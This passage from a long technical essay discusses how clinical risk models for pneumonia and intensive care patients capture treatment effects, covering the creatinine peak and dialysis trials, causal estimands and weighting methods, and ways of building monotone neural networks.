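They give blood urea nitrogen, another measure of kidney function, as an example of a problem that has shrunk. In MIMIC-II, risk rose steeply between 20 and 35 mg/dL and then stayed level up to 100. Much of the steep rise has gone in later releases, which they attribute to better treatment protocols and to scores that combine several measurements. In the pneumonia data, risk rose rapidly from 30 to 40 mg/dL and then levelled off. The break at 40 was sharper for men than for women, perhaps because doctors applied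 a threshold more strictly to men. In the MIMIC records, jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 have also smoothed out over the years, although one at 80 remains.

Suppose the developers had forced the creatinine and sodium curves never to fall as severity increased, before anyone had looked at them. With equal numbers of patients at each level, the tool GAM Changer uses for this would change the bottom row of the table above to 5%, 10% and then 14% at every level from 3 to 6. That looks like an ordinary levelling off, and nobody would guess from it that patients at level 6 survive more often than those at level 4. Nor would anyone have had a reason to compare the creatinine curve with the dialysis records, or to ask why patients with a sodium level of 145 fared worse than those above 155. APACHE II already has this problem, because its points for creatinine only go up.

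### Does the creatinine peak show that dialysis works?

Lengerich and colleagues write that only prospective studies could establish a causal link between thresholds and deaths. For creatinine, other researchers have collected some relevant evidence, and most of it counts against inferring such a link.

If dialysis explained the whole pattern, the pattern should disappear among patients who all received dialysis. *Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) covered 1,600 such patients in American intensive care units. Within 30 days, 44.9% of those with creatinine below 4 mg/dL had died, compared with 21.9% of the rest. After adjustment for age, other illnesses, ventilation and laboratory results, the odds of death were still 1.77 times as high in the low-creatinine group. The team found the same pattern in 694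 patients from the MIMIC-III database.

Chang and colleagues suggest several explanations unrelated to dialysis. Muscle produces creatinine, so patients who are wasted or malnourished have less of it. Excess fluid dilutes it, and 30% of the low-creatinine group had a large excess, compared with 14% of the others. The low-creatinine patients also had more trouble with organs other than the kidneys. A patient with moderate creatinine can therefore be sicker than one with high creatinine.

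The comparison also has a selection problem. Doctors rarely put someone with a creatinine of 2.5 on dialysis unless something else is badly wrong, so the low-creatinine group may have been sicker than untreated patients with the same creatinine in the MIMIC records.

Long-term dialysis patients may also lower the curve, because they have high creatinine most of the time but survive intensive care fairly well. The review *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* describes a comparison in which 20.8% of 797 patients with permanent kidney failure died in intensive care, against 54.1% of 1,847 patients who needed dialysis for a sudden kidney injury. If many of the MIMIC patients with very high creatinine were on long-term dialysis, risk would fall at that end of the curve even if the hospital treated everyone alike. Chang and colleagues excluded long-term dialysis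 patients, so this explanation is separate from theirs.

A large randomized trial, STARRT-AKI, tested a policy close to the suggested wider use of dialysis. It enrolled critically ill patients with severe kidney injury at 168 centres in 15 countries. One group was to start dialysis within 12 hours of qualifying, while the other waited until a conventional reason for dialysis arose or the injury persisted. *A Bayesian reanalysis of the Standard versus Accelerated Initiation of Renal-Replacement Therapy* (Zampieri, da Costa and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 2,927 patients and estimated a difference in 90-day mortality of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from -3.3 to 3.4. The early group had about three and a half fewer days alive and free of dialysis. According to the review *Recent developments in acute kidney injury*, about 40% of the patients who waited never needed dialysis.

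The trial does not fully rule out the hypothesis, because it changed the timing of dialysis and did not set a creatinine threshold. The meta-analysis *Accelerated versus standard initiation of renal replacement therapy for critically ill patients* pooled ten trials with 4,753 patients and found that starting early had no overall effect on mortality. Among patients on continuous dialysis, the treatment in the MIMIC-IV curve, early starters died less often, but such subgroup results often fail to replicate. A hospital that took the creatinine peak as a reason to start dialysis earlier would probably have given its patients more dialysis and saved few, if any.

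The sodium finding has not been tested in a comparable way here. The treatment records support it only modestly, because doctors would give more water to patients with very high sodium whether or not the extra water saved lives.

### Jumps that no treatment caused

Jumps at round numbers can come from how people record numbers. American hospitals give extra care to newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams, and an earlier study had found that babies just below this cutoff died less often than those at or just above it, apparently because of that care. Barreca, Guldi and colleagues (2010) re-examined the birth records from 1983 to 2002 in *Running and Jumping Variables in RD Designs*. Some hospitals rounded the weights, and rounded weights were more common among babies who were in poor health or whose mothers had little education. Because a baby recorded at exactly 1,500 grams counts as above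 the cutoff, the group just above it contained too many babies who were already at higher risk.

Barreca and colleagues then tested every multiple of 100 grams from 1,000 to 3,000 as a cutoff, including many where they had no reason to expect a change in care. At nearly all of them, babies just below the cutoff seemed to do better. When they removed babies whose weights were multiples of 100 grams or whole ounces, the effect at 1,500 grams shrank almost to zero.

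In the journal version, *Saving Babies?*, Barreca and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that the original result depends heavily on babies right at the threshold. Bharadwaj, Løken and Neilson (2013), in *Early Life Health Interventions and Academic Achievement*, used records from Chile and Norway and found that children who received extra care at birth had lower mortality and did better at school.

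When Lengerich and colleagues' method finds a jump at a round number, treatment isn't necessarily the cause. Rounding is probably a minor problem for creatinine and sodium, which laboratory machines measure. It could matter more for the jump in pneumonia deaths at a systolic blood pressure of 80, since staff in the 1980s often read blood pressure off a dial. One check would be to look for jumps at round numbers where no guideline changes the treatment, as Barreca and colleagues did with birth weights.

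Sparse data can also produce jumps and peaks. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on resampling to flag the uncertain parts of a curve. But resampling measures only the effect of chance. If the records contain rounded values, or lack a field for long-term dialysis, all 100 resamples will have the same fault.

### Inspect first, then edit a copy

Caruana and the physician Mark Nunnally worked on both this study and GAM Changer. Lengerich and colleagues list the ability to edit a GAM among their reasons for using one. A hospital can keep an association in one copy of the model and correct it in another. It could use the original to monitor its death rates and look for treatment effects, and the edited copy to help with admissions. GAM Changer, Wang and colleagues' tool, makes this easy because it keeps earlier versions.

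Experts should inspect a pattern before editing it, because the right edit depends on the cause. If dialysis lowers the risk of patients with very high creatinine, someone should raise that end of the curve in the admissions copy. If long-term dialysis patients pull that end down, the model needs an input that identifies them, and the curve for everyone else may then rise without any editing. If the dip comes from a handful of unusual patients, smoothing is enough. An automatic monotone repair would produce the same curve in all three cases.

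It was reasonable for the physician to flatten the fever dip in the sepsis model, since the tool's purpose is to warn about sick children. But if doctors really had delayed treatment to see whether fever medicine worked, some children with sepsis may have been treated too late, and the hospital could check their records to find out.

A hospital can protect patients before it finishes such an investigation. It can save the original model, cautiously edit the admissions copy the same day and revise it later. Finding that earlier dialysis saves nobody would not make the original safe for admissions. Patients with a creatinine of 6 may still depend on the dialysis they already get, and they could lose their place in intensive care if the model ranks them as low risk.

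## The case for changing what the model estimates

Editing a model and keeping a second copy both start from an estimate of risk under current care. Many researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, would question that starting point. In their view, the doctors and the models in the pneumonia project could both be right, because the doctors had untreated risk in mind and the models estimated risk under current care. If so, neither view has to override the other. These researchers would say the mistake came earlier, when the project used the risk of death in hospital as a stand-in for the risk at home.

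In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) make this case with the asthma example among others. They want developers to state from the start which treatment decision a model should support, and to choose the estimand (the precisely defined quantity the model estimates) to match. They add that more data and more flexible algorithms will not solve the problem.

### Four questions about the same patient

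A European Medicines Agency guideline describes five ways for a clinical trial to handle treatments that patients start partway through. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues adapted four of them to prediction models. As before, $T$ is the time until the event, $t_{\mathrm{hor}}$ is the end of the period of interest and $X(0)$ is what the doctor knows at the start. They add $V$, the time when the patient starts the treatment.

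The "ignore treatment" strategy gives risk under current care, $P(T \le t_{\mathrm{hor}} \mid X(0))$. QRISK3, the heart attack and stroke model from the previous section, is an example. The "composite" strategy counts the treatment itself as a bad outcome:

$$P(\min(T, V) \le t_{\mathrm{hor}} \mid X(0))$$

The model could estimate the chance that the patient either has the event or starts treatment within the period. For example, a heart model might predict the chance of cardiovascular death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow, on the assumption that a patient who has the procedure would soon have had a heart attack without it.

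The "while untreated" strategy counts an event only if it comes before the treatment:

$$P(T \le t_{\mathrm{hor}},\, T < V \mid X(0))$$

An example is the chance of dying on the waiting list for a liver transplant. Finally, the "hypothetical" strategy gives untreated risk:

$$P(T^{v=\infty} \le t_{\mathrm{hor}} \mid X(0))$$

Here $T^{v=\infty}$ is the time the event would happen if the patient never started treatment. For example, a couple deciding about fertility treatment would want to know their chance of pregnancy without it.

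Only the hypothetical strategy can guide the decision to start the treatment. Predictions from the other three depend on how often and how soon doctors treated similar patients in the past, so they become wrong if doctors use them to change who gets treated.

Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all four quantities for 2,045 Dutch patients who were starting dialysis, with a kidney transplant as the treatment and death within ten years as the event. The table shows their estimates for a 50-year-old whose blood is filtered by machine, alongside the same quantities for the invented example of 10,000 pneumonia patients, where the treatment is intensive care.

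| Strategy | Chance of | Dialysis patient aged 50 | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore treatment | death, with or without treatment | 43% | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Composite | death or treatment | 95% | 92% | 20.8% |
| While untreated | death before any treatment | 34% | 2% | 10.8% |
| Hypothetical | death if treatment never starts | 59–62% | 20% | 12% |

So asthma lowers two of these risks and raises the other two, all in the same 10,000 patients.

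The composite figure for asthma has the sign that doctors expect, but mostly because they already send asthmatics to intensive care. Using a composite resembles the relabelling repair, which counted asthmatic patients as deaths, except that the composite's definition makes clear what is counted. A composite can also hide real differences. In the kidney data, the composite curves for patients aged 50 and 70 were almost the same because the younger patients were less likely to die but more likely to get a transplant.

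The range of 59–62% comes from four ways of estimating the same untreated risk. Two used only age and type of dialysis, and the other two also used body mass index, blood calcium and a score for other illnesses. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, because surgeons presumably prefer fitter patients for transplants. If even the longer list does not fully capture fitness, all four methods overestimate the risk that patients who got a transplant would have faced without one.

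### Estimating untreated risk

The simplest method is to include the treatment as an input and set it to zero when predicting. In the invented example, a model with inputs for asthma, intensive care and their combination would predict a 20% risk of death for an asthmatic in ordinary care, which is the death rate among the 100 asthmatics who received it.

The method fails if the treated patients differed in ways that the model leaves out. Van Geloven and colleagues give an example from PREDICT, a heart disease model developed on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, takes blood pressure medicine and has a systolic pressure of 120, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes the entry to no medicine, the predicted risk drops to 8%. Stopping her medicine on this basis would be a mistake, because people usually take it after having had high blood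 pressure, and the model has no input for that history.

Training only on untreated people does not help, because it would again give about 8%. Some developers train only on treated people instead. A review of models for patients on a heart-lung machine found that all 58 studies had done so, although 11 of them were meant to help doctors decide whether to put a patient on the machine.

Weighting is a better method. It lets untreated patients represent similar patients who got the treatment. An asthmatic in the invented example had a 10% chance of ordinary care, so each of the 100 who received it counts as 1/0.10, or ten, patients. Their 20 deaths become 200 among 1,000, a weighted death rate of 20%. Each of the 8,100 other patients in ordinary care counts as 1/0.90 patients, so their 972 deaths become 1,080 among 9,000, a weighted rate of 12%. Here weighting gives the same answer as setting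 the treatment to zero, because asthma is the only input and the doctor decides about intensive care only once.

The two methods differ when doctors make decisions over several years. A patient's cholesterol may rise in the third year and prompt a prescription for statins. The model cannot use that later measurement as an input, because nobody knows it when making the prediction. Nor can the developer simply keep the people who never took statins, since they tend to be those whose health held up. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in*, give each patient $i$ this weight:

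$$w_i = \prod_{k=0}^{K} \frac{P(A_k = a_{ik} \mid \text{earlier treatment},\, X_0)}{P(A_k = a_{ik} \mid \text{earlier treatment},\, X_0, \dots, X_k)}$$

Here $A_k$ is 1 for treatment in year $k$ and 0 for none, $a_{ik}$ is what the patient actually got, and $X_k$ is the patient's measurements that year. Someone who stayed off statins despite rising cholesterol gets a weight above 1, because the later measurements made that outcome less likely than it had seemed at the start. The developer then fits a marginal structural model to the weighted records:

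$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_X X_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K} \beta_k A_k$$

Setting every $A_k$ to zero gives the untreated risk for a patient with starting measurements $X_0$.

Sperrin and colleagues tested this on simulated patients, half of whom were on treatment at each of two times. In one scenario, if doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 40%, they would treat 29.2% of patients using the marginal structural model, 14.9% using a model trained on patients who were untreated at the start, and 2.9% using a model that ignored treatment. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers knew everything that influenced treatment, which they might not with real patients.

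The difference was much smaller in the records of 2,974,812 English patients, only 5.7% of whom started statins during the study. The marginal structural model put 26.2% of patients above a 10% threshold, compared with 22.6% for the ordinary model. Its predictions also fitted better among people who never took statins. But those people may have been healthier than average, so this test has the selection problem that the weights are meant to remove.

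### Three assumptions and how they fail

Van Geloven and colleagues set out three assumptions that all of these methods depend on. Exchangeability means that treated patients, had they gone untreated, would have fared like untreated patients with the same recorded findings. Consistency means that a patient's risk in a world without the treatment is the same as their risk if they go untreated in this one. Positivity means that the data include both treated and untreated patients of every kind, or at least enough of them to estimate risk for the missing kinds.

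In the invented example, the 20% estimate depends on only 100 patients. With 20 deaths, its 95% interval is

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}}$$

or roughly 12% to 28%. That range covers only chance. The estimate is valid only if nothing except asthma and luck decided who went to intensive care. If doctors picked the sickest asthmatics, the 100 they left on the ward were the milder cases, and 20% is too low.

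Consistency might also fail if the hospital used the estimate to send people home, because patients who get worse at home can't reach intensive care within minutes, as they could on a ward. The real pneumonia database contains only hospital patients, so there is no positivity for the choice between hospital and home.

Covid-19 models show that choosing the right estimand is not enough without exchangeability. Of the 33 papers that Prosepe and colleagues reviewed, only five clearly matched their analysis to their purpose, and all five used a composite outcome. None estimated untreated risk. The team then applied all four strategies to 22,251 Dutch hospital patients, again with intensive care as the treatment. For a 75-year-old man with two other conditions, the estimated risk of death within 28 days was 40% under current care and 39% without intensive care. Taken literally, these estimates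 mean that intensive care slightly raised his risk. Prosepe and colleagues blame unmeasured confounding, since the data lacked breathing rate and oxygen level, which doctors consider when deciding on intensive care. The estimate was therefore no use for deciding whom to admit, although the estimand was right.

The same difficulty appears in pneumonia. *Association of intensive care unit admission with mortality among older patients* covered 1,112,394 Americans over 64 who were hospitalized with pneumonia from 2010 to 2012. Those in intensive care died more often than those on ordinary wards, presumably because they were sicker. The researchers therefore treated patients' distance from a hospital that used intensive care a lot as a natural lottery. Among patients who lived relatively close to one, 36% went to intensive care, compared with 23% of those who lived farther away. For the 13% of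 patients whose admission seemed to depend only on distance, the estimated risk of death was 14.8% with intensive care and 20.5% without. This approach, called instrumental variable analysis, replaces exchangeability with the assumption that distance affects survival only through intensive care. The assumption would fail if hospitals that use intensive care more are also better in other ways.

Such methods do not always find a benefit. In *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients*, mortality among pneumonia patients on ventilators was 7.2 percentage points lower in intensive care when the researchers matched similar patients, and 10.1 points lower when they used distance as the natural lottery. But *Benefits of ICU admission in critically ill patients*, which used the doctor's specialty instead, found no significant effect on hospital deaths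 among 8,201 patients with various illnesses.

Some statisticians avoid hypothetical estimands because nobody can test the assumptions on the data, and would rather "stick to this world". Van Geloven and colleagues reply that the model's use should determine the estimand, and that developers should report how uncertain the assumptions make the result. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to another article's claim that prediction models without a causal basis may be futile or even harmful. They point out that a model can predict an outcome well from inputs that do not cause it. This is a fair argument for estimating risk under current care for uses like bed planning, but it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to send home.

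### Borrowing the effect from trials

When developers cannot estimate a treatment's effect from the records, they can sometimes take it from randomized trials. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a heart disease model whose developers took the effect of statins from outside sources such as trials, and calls this approach pragmatic and promising. To do this, the developer fixes the treatment's weight at the trial value and fits the other weights to the data. This is close to a hand edit, but the new number comes from an experiment. It still needs care, because a treatment's effect in log odds can depend on which other inputs are in the model.

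Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, tested several versions on the records of 4 million British patients. They note that ordinary models commonly give blood pressure medicine a weight with the wrong sign, as PREDICT does. Fixing the weight corrects the sign but causes a new error at the next visit. Suppose a patient's systolic pressure falls from 140 to 130 on the medicine. The model then lowers the predicted risk once for taking the medicine and again for the lower pressure, even though the medicine works by lowering pressure. The team solves this by continuing to enter 140, the last pressure measured before treatment.

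Another version of the model handles several treatments through their effects on blood pressure and other risk factors. Its predictions were off by about 0.5 percentage points on average, but splitting the model in two reduced the error to 0.1 points. An ordinary prediction model estimates the patient's risk at the first visit, using whatever associations it has learned, and a causal model then adjusts that risk for any change in treatment. A developer can therefore keep a counterintuitive association where it helps estimate initial risk and still use a causal estimate for the treatment decision. However, this method requires the developer to know how each treatment works.

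*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) predicts outcomes if patients became more or less likely to get a treatment, with text-message reminders as its example. This requires less from the data than predicting outcomes with no treatment at all. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) recommends prediction under intervention for intensive care. But most available models for autoimmune diseases of the central nervous system still estimate risk under the care patients happened to get, according to *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, a review from October 2026.

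### When the records do not show the treatment

The main objection to changing the estimand is that the necessary data often do not exist. The pneumonia database does not record intensive care, so nobody could have used it to weight patients or to set the treatment to zero. A developer would need outside estimates of the share of patients treated, $\pi$, and of the ratio $\rho$ between the risk with treatment and the risk without. If $r$ is the observed risk, the untreated risk is

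$$u = \frac{r}{1 - \pi(1 - \rho)}$$

In the invented example, 90% of asthmatics went to intensive care, which cut their risk to a quarter. The formula correctly gives their untreated risk as 0.065/(1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or 20%. The study of older Americans implies a much weaker effect, with a ratio of 14.8 to 20.5, or 0.72. With that ratio, the untreated risk would be 8.7% for the asthmatics and 11.4% for the others, so asthma would look protective even without intensive care.

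The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the doctors' explanation of the real asthma pattern. If intensive care had that weaker effect in the 1980s, and 60% of asthmatics received it compared with 30% of other patients, it would have lowered the asthmatics' risk by about 9% relative to the others, which is roughly half the association in the database. The rest would need another cause, such as earlier arrival at the hospital. The American estimate is very uncertain, though, with an interval from 0.9 to 10.6 percentage points, and intensive care may help asthmatics more than other patients.

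Treatment can also be so common that there is nobody to compare with. If all 1,000 asthmatics in the example had gone to intensive care, the records would contain no untreated asthmatic. A model that simply adds up log odds would still produce a number. It would take the asthmatics' 5% risk in intensive care and add the difference that intensive care makes for other patients:

$$\ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} + \left(\ln\frac{0.12}{0.88} - \ln\frac{0.03}{0.97}\right) \approx -1.46$$

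This corresponds to a risk of 18.8%, which is close to the true 20% only because the example gives both groups a similar benefit. A user of the model might not realize that the figure depends on that assumption.

Another option is to use records from before a treatment existed. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) examines this approach, in which a model trained on earlier or outside patients predicts how today's treated patients would have done without the treatment. The approach works if those predictions are accurate. That is doubtful for pneumonia, since a hospital without intensive care probably differed from a modern one in many other ways.

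### What experts contribute

Expert knowledge is therefore still necessary, but as an assumption about why patients got the care they did. In the example, the data show that 20% of the 100 asthmatics in ordinary care died. They cannot show how many of the other 900 would have died without intensive care. A sensitivity analysis tries out different answers. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (2026) uses a model with a single number, $\gamma$, for the difference in log odds:

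$$\ln\frac{u_1}{1-u_1} = \ln\frac{u_0}{1-u_0} + \gamma$$

Here $u_0$ is the 20% risk among the 100, and $u_1$ is the unknown untreated risk of the 900. Exchangeability means $\gamma$ is 0, so the odds ratio $e^\gamma$ is 1.

| Odds ratio $e^\gamma$ | Untreated risk of the 900 | Untreated risk of all 1,000 asthmatics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 5% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 12% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 32% |

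If doctors sent the sickest asthmatics to intensive care, the ratio is above 1 and the untreated risk is above 20%. If they kept out patients too frail to benefit, the ratio could be below 1. At a ratio of 0.5, the risk for untreated asthmatics would be no higher than the 12% estimated for everyone else. At 0.21, intensive care would have made no difference to the asthmatics' risk.

*Vector incremental treatment effects* (2026) proposes a similar procedure with risk ratios, in which the analyst loosens the assumption step by step until the conclusion changes, then judges whether so large a departure is believable. Hait (2026), in *confoundvis*, gives an example with 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had a catheter placed in the heart. The catheter was associated with 6.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. To explain this away, a hidden factor present in 40% of the catheter patients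 and 20% of the others would have to multiply the odds of death by 6.37. The recorded factors multiplied the odds by between 0.7 and 1.4, so a single hidden factor that strong seems unlikely. If only 30% of the catheter patients had the factor, though, it would have to multiply the odds by about 700. Hait treats the comparison with recorded factors as informal, since a hidden factor need not resemble them.

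An expert who redraws the asthma curve has to supply the final number, such as the 0.61 in log odds from the earlier example. In a sensitivity analysis, the expert instead makes a claim about how the hospital chose patients for intensive care, and the number follows from that claim and the data. Colleagues who worked there can dispute the claim, and someone can check it against patients' charts. The claim may not have to be precise. If the hospital sends home everyone with a risk below 8%, it would keep the asthmatics as long as the odds ratio is above about 0.29, so a doctor who is confident that intensive care took the sicker asthmatics does not need to know whether the ratio is 1 or 2.

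## How neural networks are made monotone

A doctor may be sure that asthma doesn't make pneumonia safer without knowing how much danger it adds. To set a monotone constraint, it is enough to know the direction of the effect. The constraint is easy to impose on a GAM, where asthma has its own curve and an editor can remove any dips. A neural network has no such curve, because the effect of asthma on its prediction can depend on every other input. Developers therefore have to build the network so that it can't violate the constraint, or prove after training that it doesn't.

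Ordinary training often fails to produce a monotone network, even when nobody disputes the direction of the relationship. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues trained networks to predict the fuel economy of cars, which should never improve as weight, engine size or horsepower increases. For up to half of the cars in the data, some change in these features moved the prediction the wrong way. In *Learning to Bound* (2026), where networks estimate upper bounds for a search algorithm, an ordinary network misordered 28.6% of the tested pairs and a constrained one misordered none.

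### Full and partial monotonicity

The earlier formula for a monotone constraint covered a single input. To cover several, let $S$ be the inputs that, according to the expert, should never lower the risk, and let $R$ be the rest. A network $f$ is monotone in $S$ if

$$f(x_S, x_R) \le f(x'_S, x_R) \quad \text{whenever } x_S \le x'_S$$

Here $x_S \le x'_S$ means that none of the inputs in $S$ goes down. The condition has to hold for every possible patient, not just those in the data. It allows an input to have no effect. If an input should never raise the risk, the developer reverses its sign and applies the same condition.

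A network is fully monotone if $S$ includes every input and partially monotone otherwise. Most applications need only partial monotonicity. For example, COMPAS, a widely used dataset of criminal records from Florida, has 13 inputs for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years, and researchers usually constrain only the four that count earlier offences.

### Why non-negative weights are enough

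Consider an invented network with two yes-or-no inputs, asthma ($a$) and fast breathing ($b$), each of which is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units add up their weighted inputs and pass the sum through an activation function. The activation here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + 2b - 1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a + b - 2)$$

The predicted log odds of death are then

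$$s = -2 + 0.5\,h_1 + 0.2\,h_2$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if the weight of $h_2$ is -0.2 instead.

| Fast breathing | Asthma | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score with weight 0.2 | Score with weight -0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | -2.0 | -2.0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 | -1.8 | -2.2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | -0.6 | -1.4 |

In the original network, asthma raises the score whether or not the patient is breathing fast, because every weight is positive. Going from no asthma to asthma cannot lower either sum, ReLU cannot turn a rise into a fall, and the output adds the results with positive weights. The constants can have any sign because they are the same for every patient. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives the general proof, which repeats this step for each layer and requires only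 that no weight is negative and no activation function ever decreases.

With the negative weight, asthma raises the score of a patient who is breathing fast but lowers the score of one who isn't. A developer who checked only patients who were breathing fast would miss the problem.

Training can raise or lower a weight, so it could easily make one negative. To prevent this, the developer lets training adjust an unrestricted number and uses its square or absolute value as the weight. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for intensive care patients that uses squared weights. The model's constraint concerns time and rests on logic more than expert opinion, since the chance that an event has happened by day 10 cannot be lower than the chance that it has happened by day 5.

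To make a network monotone in only some of its inputs, the developer restricts only the paths that start at those inputs. In *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022) label each input 1, -1 or 0. In the first layer, inputs labelled 1 get non-negative weights, those labelled -1 get non-positive weights, and those labelled 0 get weights of any sign. All weights in later layers are non-negative. The unconstrained inputs can also pass through an ordinary network of any design before they join the others.

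### Curves that can only get steeper

A network with non-negative weights and ReLU activations can only represent convex functions. The graph of ReLU bends only upward, and adding such curves with non-negative weights, or feeding one into another, never creates a downward bend. As an input increases, the score can therefore rise at the same rate or faster, but it can never level off. Jeanselme and colleagues write that networks with positive weights can approximate any monotone function, but this depends on the activation and is false for ReLU.

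Many medical risks level off, as the blood urea nitrogen curve in the pneumonia data does at 40 mg/dL. A ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot reproduce that curve, however many units it has. Runje and Shankaranarayana show the same failure with $x^3$ between -1 and 1, which flattens as it approaches zero from the left. Increasing the number of units from 2 to 32 did not significantly improve the fit.

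The restriction matters even for a yes-or-no input, whose two values can't form a curve. In the table, asthma adds 0.2 to the score of a patient who is breathing normally and 0.9 to the score of one who is breathing fast. No network of this type could make asthma add less for the patient who is breathing fast, even if the records clearly showed that asthma mattered less in such patients.

### Activations that level off

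The older remedy was a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. In 2010 Daniels and Velikova proved that networks with sigmoid units and positive weights can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired if the inputs lie in a closed, bounded region. A function of $k$ inputs needs at most $k$ hidden layers.

Networks with non-negative weights are hard to train. A sigmoid's outputs are all positive, so with non-negative weights nothing cancels out, and the next layer receives large sums that fall on the flat part of its sigmoids. Changing a weight then barely changes the prediction, and training slows down. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) measured the average gradient, which training uses to adjust weights. It was 0.0019 in a sigmoid network with four layers and half that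 with ten. With ReLU and non-negative weights, it rose from 3.54 with four layers to 3,311 with ten.

Runje and Shankaranarayana keep ReLU and add two activations derived from it. One is its reflection, $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which leaves negative inputs unchanged and turns positive ones into zero, so it bends downward. The other is bounded and cuts its input off at -1 and 1. Each layer uses a mixture of the three. They prove that such networks, with at most $k$ layers, can approximate any continuous monotone function of $k$ inputs on a closed, bounded region. The proof also works if ReLU is replaced by any activation that is increasing, convex, bounded below and zero at zero. It uses only the bounded units, but in the experiments networks with mostly the other two kinds were easier to train.

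It turns out that ReLU and its reflection are enough without the bounded activation. Take the urea curve, with $x$ as the measurement in mg/dL. One ReLU unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}((x-30)/10)$, and a reflected unit in the next layer computes

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-(h - 1))$$

The result is 0 at 25 mg/dL, 0.5 at 35 and 1 at 60. The curve is flat below 30, rises between 30 and 40, and is flat above 40. Larger weights would make the rise as sharp as a step, and many small steps added together can approximate any rising curve.

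Sartor and colleagues extend this idea to any number of inputs. They prove that a network with three hidden layers and non-negative weights can pass exactly through any finite set of points from a monotone function, provided that its activations never decrease and the side on which they saturate alternates from layer to layer. An activation saturates on one side if it approaches a fixed value there, as ReLU does on the left and its reflection does on the right.

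In the proof, the early layers carve the space of inputs into regions, and the output layer stacks them:

$$g(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big(f(x_j) - f(x_{j-1})\big)\,\mathbf{1}[x \in A_j]$$

The points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are ordered by value, and $f(x_0)$ stands for the starting level $b$. The term $\mathbf{1}[x \in A_j]$ is 1 inside region $A_j$, which contains exactly the data points whose value is at least $f(x_j)$, and 0 outside it. Suppose three patients have scores of -2.0, -1.5 and -0.6. The network starts at -2.0, adds 0.5 for the upper two patients, and adds a further 0.9 for the highest. Every addition is positive, so no weight has to be negative. But the construction uses a separate unit for each data point in some layers. It proves that a suitable network exists, but doesn't show that training will find it.

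A surprising corollary is that a four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function, although the same network with non-negative weights cannot. Two layers of non-positive weights reverse the direction twice, so the function remains increasing, and the ReLU between them acts like its reflection through the origin, −ReLU(−x).

| Result | Weights | Activation | Layers |
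|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels and Velikova | Positive | Sigmoid | At most $k$ hidden layers for $k$ inputs |
| Runje and Shankaranarayana | Non-negative after the first layer | An increasing convex activation, its reflection and a bounded version | At most $k$ for $k$ inputs |
| Sartor and colleagues, main theorem | Non-negative | Non-decreasing, saturating on alternate sides | Three hidden layers and an output layer |
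| Sartor and colleagues, corollary | Non-positive | Non-decreasing, saturating on at least one side | Four |

In practice, Sartor and colleagues let the weights take either sign. They split each layer's weights into a positive part $W^+$ and a negative part $W^-$, and compute

$$y = W^+\sigma(x) + W^-\sigma(-x) + b$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation. As $x$ increases, $\sigma(-x)$ can only fall, and multiplying by a negative weight turns the fall into a rise. In their measurements, the average gradient stayed between 0.010 and 1.259 for networks of four to ten layers. They leave open whether activations that never saturate, such as Leaky ReLU, could work too.

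### Lattices and min-max networks

A lattice is a table of scores for combinations of input values, and it interpolates between them. For asthma and fast breathing it has four entries, as in the invented example. To make it monotone, the developer requires each entry with asthma to be at least as high as the matching entry without it. With two grid values per input, the table doubles in size with each added input, so the 13 inputs of COMPAS would need 8,192 entries. Ensembles of small lattices and deep lattice networks avoid this doubling, but they are still large. Runje and Shankaranarayana described deep lattice networks as the most widely used method in practice, and reported 31,403 parameters for one on COMPAS, compared with 2,317 for their own network.

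Min-max networks date from the 1990s. They compute weighted sums of the inputs with non-negative weights, take the smallest sum in each group, and output the largest of those, so raising an input can never lower the output. Researchers long dismissed them as hard to train, but *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found them and a smoothed successor quite effective on six public datasets.

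### Limiting the slope

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, leave the signs of the weights free and limit their size. This keeps the slope of the network $g$ in every input between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. They then add a term that rises at the rate $\lambda$ in each constrained input:

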